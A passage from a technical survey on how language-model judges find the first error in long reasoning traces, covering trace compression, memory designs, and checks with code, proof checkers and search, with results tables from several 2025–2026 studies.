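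Summarising a trace reduces the total number of tokens read only if several verdicts are needed, because the summariser has to read the full trace once. Wu and colleagues report majority votes over eight verdicts. For the 150-step trace above, that would mean reading 480,000 tokens without a summary, or 76,000 with a 2,000-token summary, including the summariser's reading.

Short solutions also made it affordable to hire experts. Wu and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, and repeated the following cycle:

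1. The current judge checks each unlabelled solution several times. If its most frequent answer makes up only a small share of the total, the solution counts as uncertain.
2. Experts label the uncertain solutions, along with some on which the judge was consistent, in case it was consistently wrong. The second group makes up a fifth of the total.
3. The judge and other strong models write verdicts on the labelled solutions, and the judge trains on those that name the right step.

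Reinforcement learning completes the training. If $\ell^*$ is the experts' index, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the judge is wrong about whether there is an error,} \\ \lambda^{|\hat{\ell} - \ell^*|} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For $\lambda = 0.5$, the judge earns 1 for the exact step, 0.5 for a neighbouring one and 0.25 for one that is two steps away. On hard solutions a judge seldom names the exact step, so a reward for exact answers alone would give it little to learn from.

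The project produced more than 40,000 expert labels. Wu and colleagues set aside about 2,200 of the labelled solutions as a benchmark, OPV-Bench, of which roughly half contain an error. The table gives accuracy over all solutions, sound and flawed, for judges working answer-blind:

| Judge | ProcessBench, exact step | ProcessBench, detection | OPV-Bench, exact step | OPV-Bench, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
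| OPV-32B | 80.9 | 95.8 | 71.9 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, before training | 75.8 | 93.3 | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 84.4 | 95.2 | 61.0 | 75.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 84.7 | 96.2 | 57.9 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.2 | 96.0 | 56.9 | 71.7 |

OPV leads by about 10 points on its own benchmark but trails the larger models on ProcessBench. Some of the lead may come from learning the expert annotators' rules. For example, the annotators did not count a step as wrong if two or three sentences would have repaired it, and only OPV had trained on labels that followed this rule.

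We also can't tell from the scores whether summarising helps. Every solution in OPV-Bench is a summary, so a judge never receives the original trace, and the labels use the summary's step numbers. If DeepSeek-V3 removed an error while summarising, experts would rightly label the resulting solution as sound.

Summaries can cause false alarms. Wu and colleagues ran OPV on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public training dataset and flagged the 53,700 that were judged to contain an error in at least six of eight verdicts. To save money, they used the solvers' own short solutions as summaries. Experts examined 50 of the flagged cases and found six false alarms. In two of these, the reasoning was correct but the summary had introduced a gap. In 19 other cases, the solver had altered the problem or added a condition, which is a good reason to keep the original problem word for word in the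 judge's prompt.

This check could reveal false alarms but not missed errors, because the experts looked only at flagged solutions. If a summary had hidden an error, the solution would most likely have passed and nobody would have examined it.

### Keep the actions, drop the commentary

A natural way to compress an agent's earlier steps is to record what it saw and did and leave out its planning. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in VAGEN, a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. VAGEN divides the agent's reasoning at each step into three parts: what it sees on the screen, what it plans to do and why, and which action it takes. A language model summarises the first and third parts and discards the second.

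In one of their examples, an agent notices a message about software updates, explains why it will install Spotify with a particular tool, and opens a terminal with a keyboard shortcut. The memory records the message and the shortcut but leaves out the explanation. The judge starts with the task, the final screenshot and this list of actions. It can then open the screenshot from any earlier step and, if that isn't enough, inspect the computer directly.

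Cui and colleagues tested the memory by running the judge without it on 361 desktop tasks. When the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.8%, or about one task. When the agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker model, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.8%, or about eight tasks. They attribute the larger drop to the weaker agent's reasoning, which contained more false statements that could mislead the judge.

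Two of the older judging methods in their experiments show a similar pattern. One reads only screenshots, and the other also reads the agent's text and actions. Adding the text and actions raised accuracy against human verdicts by 1.0 point for the strong agent and lowered it by 1.4 points for the weak one. The differences are small, but both comparisons suggest that a solver's commentary is more likely to reduce a judge's accuracy when the solver is unreliable.

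VAGEN judges only whether the agent completed the task, but locating an error may require the reasoning it discards. If an agent deletes the wrong file because it misread an instruction, the list of actions shows the deletion but not the misreading, which may have happened many steps earlier. This design is hardly usable for written mathematics, where the reasoning is the whole trace.

### Store checked steps and fetch the relevant ones

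Another approach keeps the earlier steps separate and gives the judge only those that the current step depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the *premises* of a step as a set of earlier steps that is just enough to check it, much like the sets that ReasoningFlow links to each piece of a trace.

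The method first asks a language model to list the premises of each step. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about every pair of steps separately, which would take 11,175 questions for a trace of 150 steps. With this approach, the model named too many premises, often including steps that mattered only indirectly because a premise depended on them.

The judge then checks each step twice. It looks for mathematical errors in the step on its own, and for logical errors in the step together with its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps. If a step passes both checks but has a wrong premise, the program labels the step a propagated error.

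To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues used short solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to four sets of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the labels, and the researchers found errors in about 6% of those they checked. GPT-4o's average accuracy in classifying steps rose from 68.5% with the full context to 79.8% with premises on GSM8K, and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. The breakdown for GSM8K solutions with wrong final answers shows where the gain came from:

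| Judge and context | Correct steps | Original errors | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

The largest gain is on propagated errors, which don't matter when the task is to find the first error. On original errors, the gain is 7 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama. But the experiment changed the prompts as well as the context. With the full context, the judge had to choose among all the error types in a single prompt, while the premise method used separate prompts and left propagated errors to a program. Some of the improvement may therefore come from simpler questions.

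Premises also led to more false alarms. On MATH solutions with correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. If its mistakes on different steps were independent, it would pass about 87% of sound ten-step solutions with the full context but only 43% with premises. In long traces, these false alarms could easily outweigh the better detection of original errors, though Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure how well the model locates the first error.

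A missing premise does more harm than an extra one, since it can make a correct step look unfounded. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on GSM8K and 90% on MATH. If it found each premise independently 90% of the time, it would find all the premises of a three-premise step only 73% of the time. The omissions did limited damage in these short solutions, where replacing GPT-4o's premises with the reference ones changed its accuracy by at most 3.5 points. Finding the premises is probably harder in a trace of several hundred steps.

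*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about what enters the memory. When a model reaches an important step while solving a problem, a second model translates the step into the proof-checking language Lean, and a third tries to prove or refute the translation. If the proof succeeds, the system stores the step with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new step, the system retrieves the three stored steps with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the Lean statement as hypotheses.

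Ospanov and colleagues tested the solver DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without this memory. With the memory, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 66.7% on AIME 2025 and from 97.0% to 97.4% on 500 MATH problems, a gain of two problems on each. The test measured problem solving, so it is weak evidence about whether the memory helps a judge find errors in a finished trace.

A Lean proof guarantees only the Lean statement, which may differ from the sentence in the trace. Human experts checked a sample of translated steps and found that 86% from MATH and 80% from AIME kept their meaning. The memory can therefore contain a proved fact that the solver never stated. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to relevance. Step 5 of the $n^3 - n$ proof and a formula from the abandoned induction may look very similar, while the assumption the judge needs, $n = 3k + 2$, shares few symbols with either.

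### Nearby steps in full, distant ones in outline

A simpler rule uses distance instead of content. Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, built ECHO to find errors in the logs of several agents working together. For each step, it prepares a context with four layers:

| Distance from the current step | What ECHO keeps | Default limit per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The full text | None |
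| 2 or 3 | The main decision | 50 words |
| 4 to 6 | A short summary of the outcome | 20 words |
| More than 6 | A milestone | 15 words |

For a step in the middle of a 150-step log, this gives three full steps and summaries of all the others, totalling at most about 2,400 words. A program writes the summaries without a language model. It searches each step for phrases such as "Therefore" or "I conclude" and copies the rest of the sentence. If it finds none, it copies the beginning of the step.

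Banerjee and colleagues compared the layers with a context of only the two neighbouring steps. They used hand-made logs from the Who&When benchmark and gave the judge the correct answers. The judge named the agent responsible for the failure in 44.7% of cases with the layers and 28.6% without them. It named the exact step in 17.0% of cases with the layers and 15.1% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.398$). An outline of distant events thus seems to help a judge identify the responsible agent, but there is no good evidence that it helps identify the step.

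The comparison is also limited because Banerjee and colleagues could run it only on a sample of the shorter hand-made logs, as both versions were expensive. They also compared the layers with a narrow window instead of the complete log, so the result shows that an outline is better than none, but not how much the judge lost without the full text.

The program that extracts the text can make mistakes that a reader of the outline would not notice. It keeps the first match for a phrase, so a step containing "So there are 17 multiples of 6. Wait, that is too big. So there are 16" would enter the memory as 17. It also treats any full stop as the end of a sentence, which turns "Therefore, the ratio is 3.5" into a ratio of 3. When a language model did the extraction instead, the full ECHO system identified the right step in 43.8% of cases, compared with 28.1% when it used the program. The language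 model version used three times as many tokens, and it again ran only on a sample of shorter logs, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

### How compression hides errors

The third step of the notebook trace, "A quarter of 48 is 14, so the discount is 14 euros", shows how much depends on the wording of a summary. Here are three ways in which a model might summarise the trace from that point:

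- "The discount is 12 euros, so the notebooks cost 36 euros, the bill is 41 euros and the change is 9 euros." The summariser has solved the problem again. A judge would rightly accept this summary, and the error would go unnoticed.
- "The discount is 12 euros, so the notebooks cost 34 euros." The summariser has corrected one number and copied the next. A judge would find an error, but in the subtraction, which was sound in the original.
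- "After the discount, the notebooks cost 34 euros." The false calculation is gone. A judge could still work out that 34 is wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the discount or the subtraction.

Language models are good at producing correct mathematics, so they could plausibly make repairs like the first two. Some prompts even encourage this. The summarising prompt that Wu and colleagues print describes the input as a "standard solution" and includes instructions to write a version without logical gaps and to add nothing that isn't in the original. The summariser cannot follow both instructions when the original has a gap.

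Compression removes other errors by design. OPV's summaries leave out abandoned attempts, which contain many of the unused errors that Lee and colleagues counted. This helps a judge find the decisive error, but if the target is the first false step, as in the physics study, the summary may have removed it.

If a judge stores every step it accepts in memory, it will also treat each error it misses as an established fact. Suppose the memory for the notebook trace contains "the notebooks cost 34 euros", and a later step correctly calculates three quarters of 48 as 36. The judge will probably mark the later step as wrong because it conflicts with the stored price. If the judge had the full text, it could at least recalculate the discount.

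Compression can easily drop a condition because the sentence still reads well without it. In the $n^3 - n$ proof, $n - 1$ is divisible by 3 when $n = 3k + 1$. If the memory contains only "$n - 1$ is divisible by 3", the judge will accept the same claim in the next case, $n = 3k + 2$, where it is false. The proof's conclusion would still be true because $n + 1$ is divisible by 3 in that case, so checking the conclusion would not expose the mistake.

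Repeated rewriting makes all such losses more likely. If a premise survives each rewrite of the memory with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, then the probability that it survives 50 rewrites is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

If each rewrite of the memory has an independent 1% chance of losing a premise, the premise has only a 0.22 probability of surviving the 149 rewrites between the first and last steps of a 150-step trace. Keeping it 95% of the time would require a loss rate of no more than about one in 2,900 rewrites. Actual losses are unlikely to be independent, because a model will tend to keep a fact that the solver uses often. The facts most at risk are those that the solver mentions once and needs again a hundred steps later.

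Finally, even a correct verdict on a summary may be hard to use. Each step in a seven-step summary of a 150-step trace covers about 21 original steps on average. If the judge flags step 3 of the summary, someone still has to find out which original steps it covers before a method like *InT* can replace the faulty one.

### Safeguards

Several of these problems shrink if the writer adds new entries to the memory without rewriting old ones. Each premise is then written only once, so there is only one chance to lose or distort it. Each entry can also include its source step number and a short quotation, as in the defect lists of *Reasoning Jury*. A program can then check that the quotation appears in that step, and the judge's verdict can refer to the original numbering. This shows where an entry came from, but not that its wording is accurate or complete. Marking each entry as "accepted by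 the judge", "proved" or "assumed" also helps keep the judge from treating them all as equally certain.

A system can also keep the full text within reach. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LightThinker++*, developed a way for a solver to do this with its own earlier reasoning. Their first version compressed each finished thought into a few special tokens and deleted the text, so the solver could not recover a detail it turned out to need. The newer version stores every step $k$ as a pair $(R_k, Z_k)$, where $R_k$ is the full reasoning and $Z_k$ a summary. The solver controls what it sees with three commands:

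- *commit* stores a finished step and leaves only its summary in view;
- *expand* replaces the summary of a chosen step with the full text;
- *fold* puts the summary back.

On standard reasoning tasks, this cut the peak number of tokens in the context by 69.9% while accuracy stayed the same. With a looser limit, the reduction was 45.0% and accuracy rose by 2.42%. On long research tasks, an ordinary agent's context reached 100,000 tokens within 60 rounds, while the trained agent's stayed between 30,000 and 40,000 even after 80 rounds.

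Zhu and colleagues tested solvers, but a judge could use the same commands. In VAGEN, the judge can similarly look at earlier screenshots, and this access mattered more than the summary did. Removing it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for the strong agent and 2.8 for the weak one. However, a judge needs a reason to reopen a source. If the summary lists a discount of 12 euros and the original listed 14, the judge can't tell from the summary that anything is wrong. A cautious system could therefore reopen the sources for every premise before it confirms an error, and also reopen the sources for a random sample of the steps it accepts.

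The remaining safeguard is to compare the summary with the original. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) used two language models to shorten about 283,000 traces each, one to 14% of the original length and the other to 9%, for use as training data. A third model, gpt-oss-120B, compared each original with its short version. It scored the short version from 1 to 5 on whether the original supported every claim, whether the essential steps remained, and whether the text was clear. It also gave an overall verdict, listed faults such as a missing step or an unsupported claim, and judged whether the short version supported the correct answer.

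The third model rated about 98% of the short versions as faithful, but only 90% to 93% of those for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with the longest traces. The model's other answers suggest that a faithful summary can still be incomplete. On GSM8K, it rated more than 99% of the short versions as faithful but only about 85% as supporting the correct answer.

We can learn little from these rates about whether errors survive compression. Griot and colleagues kept only traces with correct final answers, and they gave that answer to the models doing the shortening. A model that corrected an error while shortening a trace could still have received a good rating, particularly if the trace contained the right value elsewhere. The check also cut the middle out of any trace longer than 40,000 characters. At 3.5 characters per token, the 150-step trace above has about 210,000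 characters, so the checking model would have received less than a fifth of it.

A more useful test for error localisation would start from traces in which people have already marked the errors, such as those in DeltaBench. A developer could compress these traces and count how many marked errors remain recognisable and linked to the right step. That count would be an upper limit on how many of the marked errors any judge could find from the compressed version alone. Running the same judge on both the full and compressed traces would then show whether the benefit of a shorter context outweighs the loss of some errors.

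## Settling doubtful steps with code, proof checkers and search

When an LLM judge's verdict on a step is uncertain, the same judge or others can reassess the step, but they may all miss the same error. A tool check avoids this problem by adding outside evidence.

### From a doubtful step to a verdict

For step 3 of the notebook trace, "A quarter of 48 is 14", a tool check goes like this:

1. The system decides that the step is doubtful.
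2. The judge restates the claim so that a tool can test it on its own: 48 ÷ 4 = 14.
3. The judge chooses a tool, here a Python interpreter.
4. The interpreter runs the calculation and returns 12.
5. The judge compares 12 with 14 and marks the step as wrong.

Simple arithmetic always produces an answer, but many checks end without one. The judge therefore needs three possible verdicts:

| Check | Confirmed | Refuted | Undecided |
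|---|---|---|---|
| One calculation in code | The result matches | The result differs | The program crashes or runs out of time |
| A general claim, tested on examples | The examples cover every case | One example contradicts the claim | No example so far contradicts it |
| A proof checker | It accepts a proof of the claim | It accepts a proof of the opposite | The system finds neither proof |
| Search | Reliable sources support the claim | Reliable sources contradict it | Sources are missing or disagree |

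A proof checker such as Lean only checks proofs. A *prover*, usually a language model trained for the purpose, has to find them. *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) describes a system that runs its prover on both a statement and its negation, so it can refute a false statement instead of just failing to prove it.

The choice of tool can be automatic. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) assigns a different check to each kind of task. For questions about documents, the verifier looks for a passage that supports the claim. For code, it reruns the developers' tests, and for mathematics, it recalculates the numerical equalities in the text. If a check returns nothing, the step gets no reward.

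### Which steps to check

The simplest measure of doubt is stated confidence, but it can be nearly useless. The small models in Theron's experiment were on average more than 95% confident in their first wrong step. Disagreement between samples is probably a better guide. If a judge accepts a step in five runs and rejects it in three, a tool check seems worthwhile. Wu and colleagues used such disagreement to choose most of the solutions for their experts. However, a judge can also be consistently wrong, and disagreement would not reveal those errors.

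The type of claim is a third guide, and it doesn't depend on the judge noticing anything suspicious. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide whether each sentence of a trace contains an objectively checkable claim. In 13 traces from DeltaBench, 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences did. The rest were sentences such as "Let us consider this approach", which no tool can confirm or refute.

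A model can also learn when to use a tool. In *ToolGate* (2026), whether the model calls a tool depends on its uncertainty at each point rather than on a fixed rule. *LocalAgent* (2026) trains a model for a different checking task, noticing inconsistencies in fine details. The training examples are first sorted by whether the model answers correctly without tools or only with them. Training then rewards tool calls on the examples that need them and slightly penalises calls on the others. The same method could work for reasoning traces, although steps labelled right or wrong are harder to obtain.

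Checking only the steps that the judge has flagged is cheap and removes many false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, raises a false alarm in about 70% of sound 60-step traces. If a tool clears 80% of the wrongly flagged steps, the effective rate falls to 0.4%, and the share of traces with a false alarm falls to

$$1 - 0.996^{60} \approx 21\%.$$

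But checking only doubtful steps does not catch errors that the judge has accepted. In the physics study, judges that read whole traces missed 38% of the errors, and those steps would never reach a tool. A system should therefore also check accepted steps when a test is easy to write and takes little compute to run.

How much of a trace a judge can check with tools depends on how fast the tools are. A computer can do the arithmetic in a trace almost instantly, so most of the time goes to having a language model write the tests. Scientific software can be much slower. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 283 seconds per query when a judge ran tools on problems about molecules and proteins, mostly because the judge had to wait for remote services. At that rate, checking all 154 steps of an average AIME trace from *Reasoning Jury* one after another would take about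 12 hours.

### A false claim about roots

Wang and colleagues print an example from Hard2Verify that a few lines of code can settle. The problem concerns sequences of positive integers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and a whole number $k \ge 2$. The task is to find every sequence for which some polynomial $P$ satisfies

$$P(a_n) = a_{n+1}a_{n+2}\cdots a_{n+k}$$

for all $n$. ($P$ must have degree $k$, leading coefficient 1 and no negative or fractional coefficients.) In step 3, the solution examines the differences $d_n = a_{n+1} - a_n$. It describes them by a recurrence whose solutions are built from powers of the roots of

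$$r^k + r^{k-1} + \cdots + r - k = 0.$$

One root is always 1. According to the solution, all the others have an absolute value below 1. Their powers would then shrink towards zero, and the differences would converge to a constant.

The claim covers every $k$, so the natural test is to look for an exception:

```python
import numpy as np

for k in range(2, 5):
    roots = np.roots([1] * k + [-k])      # r^k + ... + r - k
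    others = [abs(r) for r in roots if abs(r - 1) > 1e-6]
    print(k, round(min(others), 3))
```

For each $k$, the program prints the smallest absolute value among the other roots. It is 2.0 for $k = 2$, 1.732 for $k = 3$ and 1.557 for $k = 4$, so none of these roots lies inside the circle. The case $k = 2$ is easy to confirm by hand:

$$r^2 + r - 2 = (r-1)(r+2).$$

The root −2 refutes the claim, and because the factorisation is exact, rounding errors can't be to blame.

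The refutation applies to the step, but not necessarily to the final answer. For $k = 2$, the recurrence allows the differences −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, which never settle. These swings would eventually make some $a_n$ negative, which the problem forbids, so a better argument than the one in the solution could still prove the conclusion.

The output also suggests a new claim, that for every $k$ all roots other than 1 lie *outside* the circle. The program can't settle this claim, because although it will never find an exception, it will always leave larger values of $k$ untested. Passing many tests can be misleading. For example, the formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every integer $n$ from 0 to 39, but at $n = 40$ it equals $41^2$.

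The new claim has a short proof. If $|r| \le 1$, each of the $k$ terms $r^k, \dots, r$ has an absolute value of at most 1. They can add up to $k$ only if they all equal 1, so $r = 1$. This follows from the triangle inequality, which the solution had also used. Wang and colleagues show that the solution's argument excluded other roots on the circle but not those outside it.

### Code as a filter for small models

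In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) used tools to help very small models check their own solutions. They first asked the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to verify sums of three to ten three-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell as the sums grew longer, but most of the decline disappeared when it could write and run code.

In the full system, a model writes up to 64 solutions to a problem. For each solution, it writes a program that repeats the calculations, an interpreter runs the program, and the model reads the output and accepts or rejects the solution. A reward model then scores the solutions. For a problem $x$, the basic rule for choosing an answer is

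$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\; f(x,y)\, r(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $f$ is 1 if the solution passed the tool check and 0 if it failed. The small models learned to write checks from examples by GPT-4o-mini.

On 500 problems from MATH, adding the filter to a one-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy by 5.2 points, enough to beat a reward model eight times larger without the filter. Adding the filter to the larger reward model raised accuracy by 4.0 points. The gains were smaller on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, at 2.7 and 1.5 points respectively. With the filter, the one-billion-parameter Llama also beat an eight-billion-parameter version, though the larger Llama had only one attempt per problem.

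The gains were clearest in algebra, number theory and counting. On geometry and on the hardest problems, accuracy fell when Kang and colleagues added the filter. They also note that the filter can't restore a correct solution it has wrongly rejected. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gentler rule, which gives solutions that pass a code check more weight in a vote. These results show that code helps a model choose between solutions, but they don't show that it improves localisation, because neither method identifies the faulty step.

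For knowledge questions, Kang and colleagues replaced the code interpreter with a search of Wikipedia. The model read three retrieved documents before deciding whether a solution's facts were right. They also tried documents that GPT-4o had written for the purpose, to estimate how well the method would work with better sources:

| Subject | Reward model alone | With Wikipedia documents | With GPT-4o documents |
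|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 31.1% | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| Economics | 40.0% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| History | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.7% |

Poor search results thus lower scores by up to 9 points. The scores in the last column are probably too high, since an ordinary search doesn't return documents that a stronger model wrote to suit the question.

### Judges that decide when to calculate

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge use code while it reasons. It combines two judges. The *forward judge* starts from the problem and checks whether each step is enough to justify the next. The *backward judge* starts from the final answer and works out what would have to be true for it to hold. This second check is meant to catch solutions that read well but ignore a condition in the problem or leave out part of a proof.

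Both judges follow the same procedure. They plan a list of checks before carrying any out, then work through the list and may run up to three short Python programs. Finally, they review their findings and declare the whole solution correct or incorrect. When the system chooses between several solutions, it averages the two judges' confidence. When it helps a solver revise a solution, it accepts the result only if both judges do.

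A single model, Qwen3-4B, plays both roles. It first trained on 15,000 examples of tool-assisted checking, then went through reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples, earning 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues tested it by having it choose the best of 128 solutions to each problem. They repeated the test without tools, on the MATH problems and on problems from the Chinese university entrance examination:

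| Judge | MATH | Entrance examination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary prompt | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| AgentV-RL without tools | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| AgentV-RL with tools | 79.0% | 57.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the structured procedure and the training. Tools added only 1.6 and 2.3 points, and between 0.2 and 2.6 points when there were fewer solutions to choose from. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is over a reward model that scores whole solutions. The gain on MATH over an ordinary prompt for the same base model is 6.6 points.

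The judges used tools sparingly, running an average of 1.6 programs when their verdict was right and 1.3 when it was wrong. In at least half of the wrong verdicts, they ran none. This might mean that more checks would have helped, or that problems that are easy to turn into code are also easier to judge. About 88% of the tool calls returned a result, and most of the others ended in a Python error.

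The two judges together used 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per solution, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the base model. Tool calls averaged only 1.6, so deliberation probably accounts for most of the increase. A developer with a limited budget could run just one judge, which takes about half as long and is still competitive.

### Turning the trace into a program

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates the entire trace into a small formal language without waiting for a judge to doubt a step. A program checks whatever it can, and a language model handles the rest.

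The translation has two stages. In the first, a language model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the trace, so it has no reason to drop a constraint that the trace violates. In the second, a model translates the trace into steps of four types:

- *Compute* steps contain an expression that a program can run and the value that the trace gives for it.
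- *Assume* steps introduce something from the problem.
- *Deduce* steps draw a conclusion from named premises, if possible by a standard rule such as "if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C".
- *Conclude* steps state the final answer.

Each step also lists the facts and earlier steps it depends on. In the notebook trace, step 3 would become a compute step with the expression `48 / 4` and the value 14. A program would calculate 12 and report an error. Step 4 would pass, because it would use the stated discount of 14, and 48 − 14 is 34. The check would therefore flag step 3, where the error occurred, and not the later steps.

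The program also checks that no step depends on a later one and that every state satisfies the constraints the program can evaluate, such as a robot never entering a forbidden square. A language model audits the deductions, assumptions, remaining constraints and conclusion. For a deduction, it receives only the premises, the rule and the claim, much like the premise method of Mukherjee and colleagues. If any check fails, the solver receives the step number and an explanation, and tries again up to five times.

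To find out how much the mechanical checks contribute, Zhong and colleagues replaced them with language-model audits. The solver in this comparison was Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, which also did the translating and auditing:

| Task | Compute steps checked by program | Solved, full system | Solved, audits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Robot planning, small worlds | 62.3% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
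| Robot planning, medium worlds | 66.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Robot planning, large worlds | 71.2% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| Family relationships | 2.8% | 69.4% | 67.9% |

Mechanical checks seem to help most on longer tasks with a lot of calculation, though the difference on AIME is only two of 30 problems. On the stories about family relationships, a program could check almost nothing, and the two versions performed nearly equally.

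Merging the two translation stages gave similar results. It lowered the score from 90.0% to 86.7% on AIME, a difference of one problem, and from 94.7% to 88.4% on planning, but raised it slightly on family relationships.

VeryTrace raised the same solver's score from 83.3% without any checking to 90.0% on AIME, and from 60.3% to 89.3% on planning. On AIME, the gains were larger for weaker solvers, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which went from 3.3% to 26.7%. But the stronger Qwen model did the checking, so part of that gain may come from Qwen rather than the formal language.

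All these figures measure repaired answers. In a small test of the checking itself, on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. These solutions average about five steps. If false alarms were independent across steps, the 11.4% rate would correspond to about 2.4% per step, and VeryTrace would reject about 77% of sound traces with 60 steps. False alarms still accumulate with mechanical checks, because a bad translation or a mistaken audit can cause one at any step.

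### Separating false facts from bad logic

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen and colleagues describe a tool that helps people inspect a trace and checks its facts and logic in different ways. Suppose a model has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It writes that the launch was in 1992, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. A search refutes the first step, because the launch was in 1990. The subtraction passes a logical check, because it follows from its premise. Together, the two results show that the error is in the date.

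The system splits the trace into sentences, picks out the checkable ones and has a language model list the premises of each. To check facts, the open-source tool Loki turns the sentence into search queries and sorts the evidence it finds into supporting, refuting and irrelevant. To check logic, a language model translates the premises and the conclusion into formulas, and Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic conditions, checks whether the conclusion follows. This check fails if the reasoning makes even a small leap or relies on an unstated assumption.

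Chen and colleagues compared the system with GPT-5 using a simple prompt for each sentence. They used the 13 DeltaBench traces, which people had labelled again sentence by sentence:

| Method | Wrong sentences found | Flagged sentences that were wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and Z3 | 80.1% | 30.6% | 0.386 |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 65.8% | 43.2% | 0.470 |

The tools found more errors but raised so many false alarms that the overall score fell. Some of these false alarms came from a deliberate choice to flag a factual error whenever sources conflict or the search finds nothing, so that a person will look at it. This is reasonable if someone reviews every flag, but an automatic system that took the earliest flag as its answer would often stop too soon. Some participants in a user study wanted the system to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence, which would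 separate undecided claims from refuted ones.

### Learning from tools without running them

*Sci-PRM* uses scientific tools only to prepare training data, because they are slow. Zhao and colleagues had strong models solve problems in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science with web search and scientific software. They collected 17,818 traces with 86,314 steps. A step counted as wrong if its code failed or ran for more than 300 seconds, or if its search returned nothing. A model continued several times from each remaining step, and the step counted as right only if enough attempts reached the correct answer. During these attempts, a language model also checked whether the solver had chosen a suitable tool, called it properly and used the result correctly.

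A model with eight billion parameters then learned to predict the labels. When it judges a new trace, it reads the recorded tool calls and outputs but runs nothing. On steps with tool calls from the problems about molecules and proteins, the trade-off was as follows:

| Judge | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.72 seconds | 51% |
| Base model with live tools | 283 seconds | 86% |
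| Sci-PRM | 0.76 seconds | 76% |

The paper's text gives 81% instead of 86% for live tools. Sci-PRM recovers much of the benefit with almost no extra computation, which makes it practical for reinforcement learning. Using it as a training reward raised a solver's accuracy on the molecule and protein problems to 54.6%, compared with 40.2% for a reward based only on final answers.

A step that leads to the correct answer isn't necessarily correct, so labels based on the final answer can be wrong. A timeout shows that the tool call was impractical, but it is only weak evidence that the step was wrong.

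All the judges in the study scored lower on steps with tool calls than on ordinary steps. GPT-5-Mini's F1 fell from 83 to 53, and Sci-PRM's fell from 83 to 56. Zhao and colleagues conclude that judges have particular trouble with scientific tools. But the F1 of random guessing also fell, from 61 to 35. Since F1 depends on how common each label is, much of the drop may come from a different mix of right and wrong steps rather than from the steps being harder to judge.

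In another test, the judges had to distinguish real scientific papers from invented ones among search results. Sci-PRM rejected 88% of the invented papers and GPT-5-Mini rejected 87%, but they accepted only 54% and 18% of the real ones, respectively. Looking up a paper in a catalogue would be a quick way to check that it exists, and much more reliable than a trained model's guess.

### Proving the wrong statement

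A Lean proof guarantees only the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the trace because translating ordinary mathematics into Lean, known as *autoformalisation*, is error-prone. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of one system's translations passed Lean's checks, but only 57.7% were faithful to the original.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that translating a step into a formal statement can reverse the verdict. *Silent correction* turns a false step into a true statement, while *error induction* turns a true step into a false one.

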